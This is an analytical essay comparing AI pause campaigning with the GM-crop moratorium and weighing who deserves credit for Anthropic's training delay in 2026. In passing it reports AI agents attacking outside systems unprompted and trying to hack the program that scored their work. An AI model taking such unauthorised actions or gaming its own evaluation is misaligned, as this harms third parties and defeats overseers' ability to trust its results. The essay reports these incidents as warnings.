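Pause advocates have an encouraging precedent in the European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops. Activists had questioned the technology since the 1980s, when most people hadn't heard of it and politicians showed little interest. Public opposition then rose quickly between 1996 and 1999, from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain. Several governments banned crops that the EU had approved, and supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products. In June 1999 five countries began blocking all new approvals, which created a de facto moratorium that lasted into the early 2000s.

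Small groups of protesters got wide coverage by dressing as superheroes at the offices of the seed company Monsanto or protesting naked at a food summit. Opinion shifted without a disaster caused by GM crops. The shift coincided with the mad cow disease crisis, the arrival of the first GM crops in Europe and the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Mad cow disease and Dolly had nothing to do with GM food, but they made people more suspicious of what scientists and companies were doing to animals and crops. PauseAI UK's plan to be ready for an event it can't predict therefore makes some sense.

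The same events make it hard to say how much the protesters achieved. Mad cow disease alone might have turned many Europeans against unfamiliar food. But activists had spent years preparing arguments and alliances, and they gave frightened shoppers and politicians something specific to oppose. They probably contributed to the moratorium, though they might have failed without those events.

In several ways, British pause campaigners face a harder task than opponents of GM crops did. Those opponents had Green parties in some national governments, whereas ControlAI has mostly reached backbenchers. lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Shoppers lost almost nothing when supermarkets dropped GM ingredients, whereas many people use AI every day. However,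 a pause on new models would let them keep the ones they have.

The largest difference is legal. A company needed approval to sell a new GM crop in Europe, so a few determined governments could block it by refusing approval. AI developers need no such approval to train a model in Britain, so campaigners have to persuade Parliament to pass a new law. Even then, a British ban would not stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence at home. The politicians who wrote to Burnham in September recognised this and asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement.

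## Who can claim the slowdown of autumn 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced measures that met a small part of what pause campaigners had been asking for. It had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It was also moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company would not use that model for research meant to make later ones more capable. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches had also slipped because Anthropic had paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved.

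Backers of responsible scaling, pause campaigners and Anthropic's employees all have some grounds to claim credit for the slowdown. Their claims may all be too strong, because Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, says the behaviour and progress of AI models changed his mind.

### Four months of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July | AI company employees publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
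| August to 1 September | OpenAI, then Anthropic, disclose that they paused some training after their AI agents attacked outside systems |
| 9 September | Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigns from Anthropic and warns of human extinction |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his first essay on slowing down |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence |
| 10 November | Anthropic says it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
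| 19 November | Anthropic lists on the stock market while protesters gather at its headquarters |
| 30 November | Amodei announces the delay in a second essay |

The employees asked for less than the letter's title suggests. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the American government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development. They did not yet ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause". Executives also signed, including Amodei, several of his co-founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

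*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control in the White House accord: internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor and a board committee. None of these would slow training, and the accord creates no legal duties, though President Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

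Zinner uses three versions of Anthropic's listing documents to trace how the company reached its November finding. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened once, and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. It did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, met the threshold by itself.

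### Has anything slowed down?

In November, Anthropic postponed a training run that had not yet begun, and outsiders can't see the original schedule. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the next weeks on the later stages of their training, as it would have done anyway. No public information rules this out. Another reader replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a trick, which is plausible, since many employees would know. METR's staff inside Anthropic could check the schedule and how the company was using its chips.

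The staff moves are better evidence of a change in conduct. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of people, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, to work on safety and security indefinitely. The next hundred or so people to move include several of its most senior capabilities leads. A company that only wanted good publicity could have found a less disruptive way to get it. The 14-day wait, which Amodei calls an experiment, is still a promise, because it begins only when Anthropic finishes training another model that advances the frontier.

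The summer pauses at both companies were more clearly outcomes, because they stopped training that was under way. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that for several weeks Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, where models learn by trial and error. By September most of that training had resumed, but some environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

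Anthropic's rivals have shown no sign yet of slowing in response to the November delay. The day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest jump in Gemini's abilities. A few days is too soon to expect a response, but Amodei's strategy depends on getting one. In *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about the summer pauses. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of each company deciding for itself.

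Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay uses up almost half its lead. This is a fair measure of what Anthropic loses, but not of how much time everyone else gains.

The speed of progress matters more for the second question. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Suppose that speed holds for a year and the delay stops all progress for six weeks. In the other 46 weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress as in 92 weeks at the old speed, which is 77 per cent more than the old yearly total. Progress would have to stop for 26 weeks to bring the year's total down to the old level.

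The 14-day wait looks even smaller. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop it. Six 14-day waits would then add 84 days, and only if no progress happened during them. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which on the same assumption would add about 12 to 18 months. Häggström wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

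Another reader of StanislavKrym's post defended Amodei with rough odds. If the chance of a good result is 80 per cent when Anthropic builds advanced AI and 60 per cent when a less careful company does, Anthropic would make a good result less likely by stopping alone. This argument holds only if stopping would not persuade anyone else to stop, and if Anthropic's presence in the race doesn't make the others go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disputes the second condition. He argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that its own practices are still woefully inadequate.

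### Amodei's account

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced "over the last few months" that companies must improve their models more slowly. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) summarises Amodei's two reasons. The first was that AI systems were helping to build their successors across the industry, including at Anthropic. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to, and had tried to hack the program that scored their work.

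He also dismissed the 2023 pause letter as premature. He wrote that the models of that time could not act as coherent agents or deceive people, so studying their alignment was like trying to learn human psychology from bacteria.

In November Amodei said that Anthropic needed time to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. No incident had caused the delay, and the company would extend it if it was dissatisfied with its progress by January. He still thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes it can be made safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that.

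This account is first-hand and fairly specific, but Amodei has reasons to tell it this way. Decision-makers tend to deny that anyone influenced them, as Dür found in European lobbying. The head of a company that had just sold shares to the public would also rather be seen as choosing caution than as giving in to protesters or hiding an accident. His September reasons are more convincing than his November ones because they include an admission that his own company was taking part in the process he feared.

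If evidence from the models caused the slowdown, we would expect precautions to follow alarming results and address the faults they revealed. The summer pauses fit this pattern closely, since Anthropic stopped the kinds of training it suspected of causing the trouble and used the time to harden its test environments and add live monitoring. The November delay is a weaker fit because Amodei says no incident prompted it, but faster progress gave him a reason to want stronger safeguards before the next run.

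The explanation also predicts that other companies with similar evidence would react similarly. OpenAI partly did, with its August pause. Google DeepMind knew about the same public incidents and has announced no comparable delay. So the evidence may have been necessary, but it wasn't enough to slow every company that saw it.

### What the policy required

In February 2026, Anthropic removed a promise to pause from its RSP. If it had kept the promise, it would have had to wait until it could protect its weights from state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought could take years. A January start would have been possible only if that security work happened to be finished by then.

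The newer text, version 3.1 from April 2026, is much less demanding. If AI dramatically speeds up Anthropic's research, the company plans to respond mainly with the security, monitoring and testing goals on its Roadmap and with Risk Reports that an outsider reviews, none of which is a delay. Zinner's description of the policy in November includes the same plans.

Version 3.1 requires Anthropic to delay in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, and must match their protection before going on. By Amodei's own account, the American companies are too close together for the first situation to apply. The second is hard to believe after a summer in which several of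 them disclosed that AI agents had broken into other people's systems. Anthropic wrote that in all other cases it "would strongly consider pausing", which leaves a delay optional.

Responsible scaling could still have contributed. The delay came 20 days after the threshold finding and is meant to improve security and alignment, both of which are in Anthropic's plans for this threshold. We would expect that timing and overlap if the policy had contributed, but a worried company with no policy would probably have chosen the same two subjects. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explains the delay without mentioning the RSP. The summer pauses also went beyond the RSP, because Anthropic had previously argued that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

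The RSP contributed most clearly to measurement, by giving Anthropic a definition of dangerous acceleration that the company had to apply and METR could dispute. The policy's original idea also survives in Amodei's proposals for Congress. He wants a law that would block companies from training or releasing models past capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. This is close to the promise Anthropic gave up in February, but the law would also bind its competitors.

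### Employees and campaigners

The language and timing of Amodei's essay give some support to the idea that the employees influenced him. Their letter was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and six weeks later he called his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". But Anthropic had already argued in research published in June that the world lacked the tools to deliberately pace AI-driven acceleration, and the letter contains almost the same phrase. It is therefore unclear whether Amodei took his language from the employees or they took theirs from the company.

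Part of the staff shift came too early for the letter to have caused it. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, more than three months before the letter and five months before Coxon resigned. When the summer pauses became public, Roon, a commentator widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story". But in the same post he hoped that next time companies would act before losing control of their agents, which suggests that he too thought the incidents had triggered the pauses.

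Coxon's resignation is a more plausible influence on the timing of the first essay. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei published the essay three days after the resignation. That was enough time to finish it, but he had probably begun thinking about it earlier, since Anthropic promised on 1 September to say more about pacing in the coming weeks.

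Amodei's theory of how companies influence each other makes employee pressure a more believable explanation for the slowdown. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in those practices. If recruits matter that much to his rivals, he has good reason to worry when safety researchers break with Anthropic, as several prominent ones did in 2026.

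The campaigners' claim depends more on dates. On 19 November more than 100 people, including Coxon, who spoke, protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Amodei announced the 14-day wait 11 days after the protest, and it concerns the practice the protesters wanted banned. But he wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, and the company had meant to start training in November, so it may have made the decision before the protest.

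The protesters also wanted far more than they got, and Amodei rejects a pause outright. Campaigners may have influenced him indirectly, by making extinction a normal topic before Coxon raised it. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, attribute September's surge in public attention first to Coxon's post and then to the chief executives' calls for a slowdown. Older campaigns may have made people more receptive, but nobody has measured this.

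Defensive acceleration has no visible claim to credit for the slowdown. Häggström counts Vitalik Buterin among the writers who now argue that companies should stop unilaterally and raise awareness, but that position is closer to pause advocacy than to anything in Buterin's original essay.

### Governments and investors

The US government had more power over Anthropic than any campaign did. In the two months before the employees' letter, export controls had forced the company to suspend two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks. Officials had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. A company that fears another such order has good reason to secure its weights and slow down before the government intervenes. But no public statement connects those orders to the November delay.

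The accord is unlikely to have caused the slowdown. It contains no request for one, and Anthropic had already promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, 17 days before Trump and the executives signed the accord.

The prospect of new laws may have mattered more. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that the balance of power in Washington was about to shift and that calls for new restrictions were growing. Amodei announced the delay and asked Congress for rules in the same essay, and legislators may take him more seriously if his company is already bearing some of the burden. If so, the delay was partly a way to lobby for regulation, which he might have wanted to do even without pressure from politicians.

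Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, but the rise is only weak evidence that any investors had asked for a delay. Rumours that weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways to defeat encryption might also have moved the price, although the company had not confirmed them and some experts thought them overblown.

### Records that would settle it

Most of the evidence so far consists of dates and public statements. Anthropic's internal records could separate the explanations much better.

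| Explanation | Record that would support it | Record that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible scaling | A memo from the Responsible Scaling Officer that uses the threshold finding to hold back the run | A decision to delay made before anyone discussed the threshold |
| Employees | Notes of executives discussing resignations or staff demands when they set the new date | A nearly final draft of the September essay from before Coxon's post, which would weaken his part of the claim |
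| Pause campaigners | Minutes that mention the protest or the coalition's statement as a reason | A decision dated before both, though earlier campaigning could still have mattered |
| Evidence from the models | Forecasts or security tests showing that the safeguards were not ready | The same results in managers' hands months earlier, with no change of plan |
| Government or investors | Messages in which officials or large shareholders asked for a delay | Messages in which they pressed for speed |
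| Ordinary scheduling | A training plan from the summer that already had a January start | Chips reserved for November that staff then reassigned to safety work |

The last row is the most urgent, since nobody deserves credit for a delay that was already scheduled. Some of the forecasts in the fourth row exist, but Anthropic redacted forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. The date of the decision would be easier to release because it would reveal no technical secrets, and it could rule out several of the claims.

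### Dividing the credit

The RSP and the pause campaign had both existed for about three years before Anthropic announced a delay of this kind, so neither can explain by itself why the delay came in November 2026. The new factors that year were the speed of AI research, the summer's incidents, open dissent among employees and the government's willingness to restrict models.

If credit depends on what would have happened without each factor, the evidence from the models deserves the most. Amodei thought the 2023 letter was premature because models were then too weak, so he probably would not have delayed anything without more dangerous ones. Anthropic might well have delayed without the RSP, but outsiders would have had no threshold finding to compare the delay with. Amodei might have acted later or done less without the employees. If Coxon's post only brought the September essay forward by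 two weeks, it deserves credit for those two weeks. It is hard to identify anything about the delay that depended on the recent protests.

Dividing credit among contributors helps the campaigners' case only under certain assumptions. Suppose the evidence was necessary, and pressure from either employees or campaigners was enough to turn it into a delay. "But for" reasoning then gives neither group any credit, because the other's pressure would have been enough. The Shapley value, with the evidence counted as a third contributor, gives the evidence two-thirds and each group a sixth. But an evaluator deciding whom to fund might treat the evidence as a fixed part of the situation, since it isn't a candidate for funding, and divide the credit between the two groups. That choice alone raises each group's share from a sixth to half.

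If pressure from employees would have been enough on its own and pressure from campaigners would not, the campaigners' share of the credit falls to zero. The public record fits this better than an equal split, because the employees could resign and Amodei depends on them to build his models. Campaigners could improve their case by finding Anthropic employees who signed the July letter or left the company because of something a campaigner told them.
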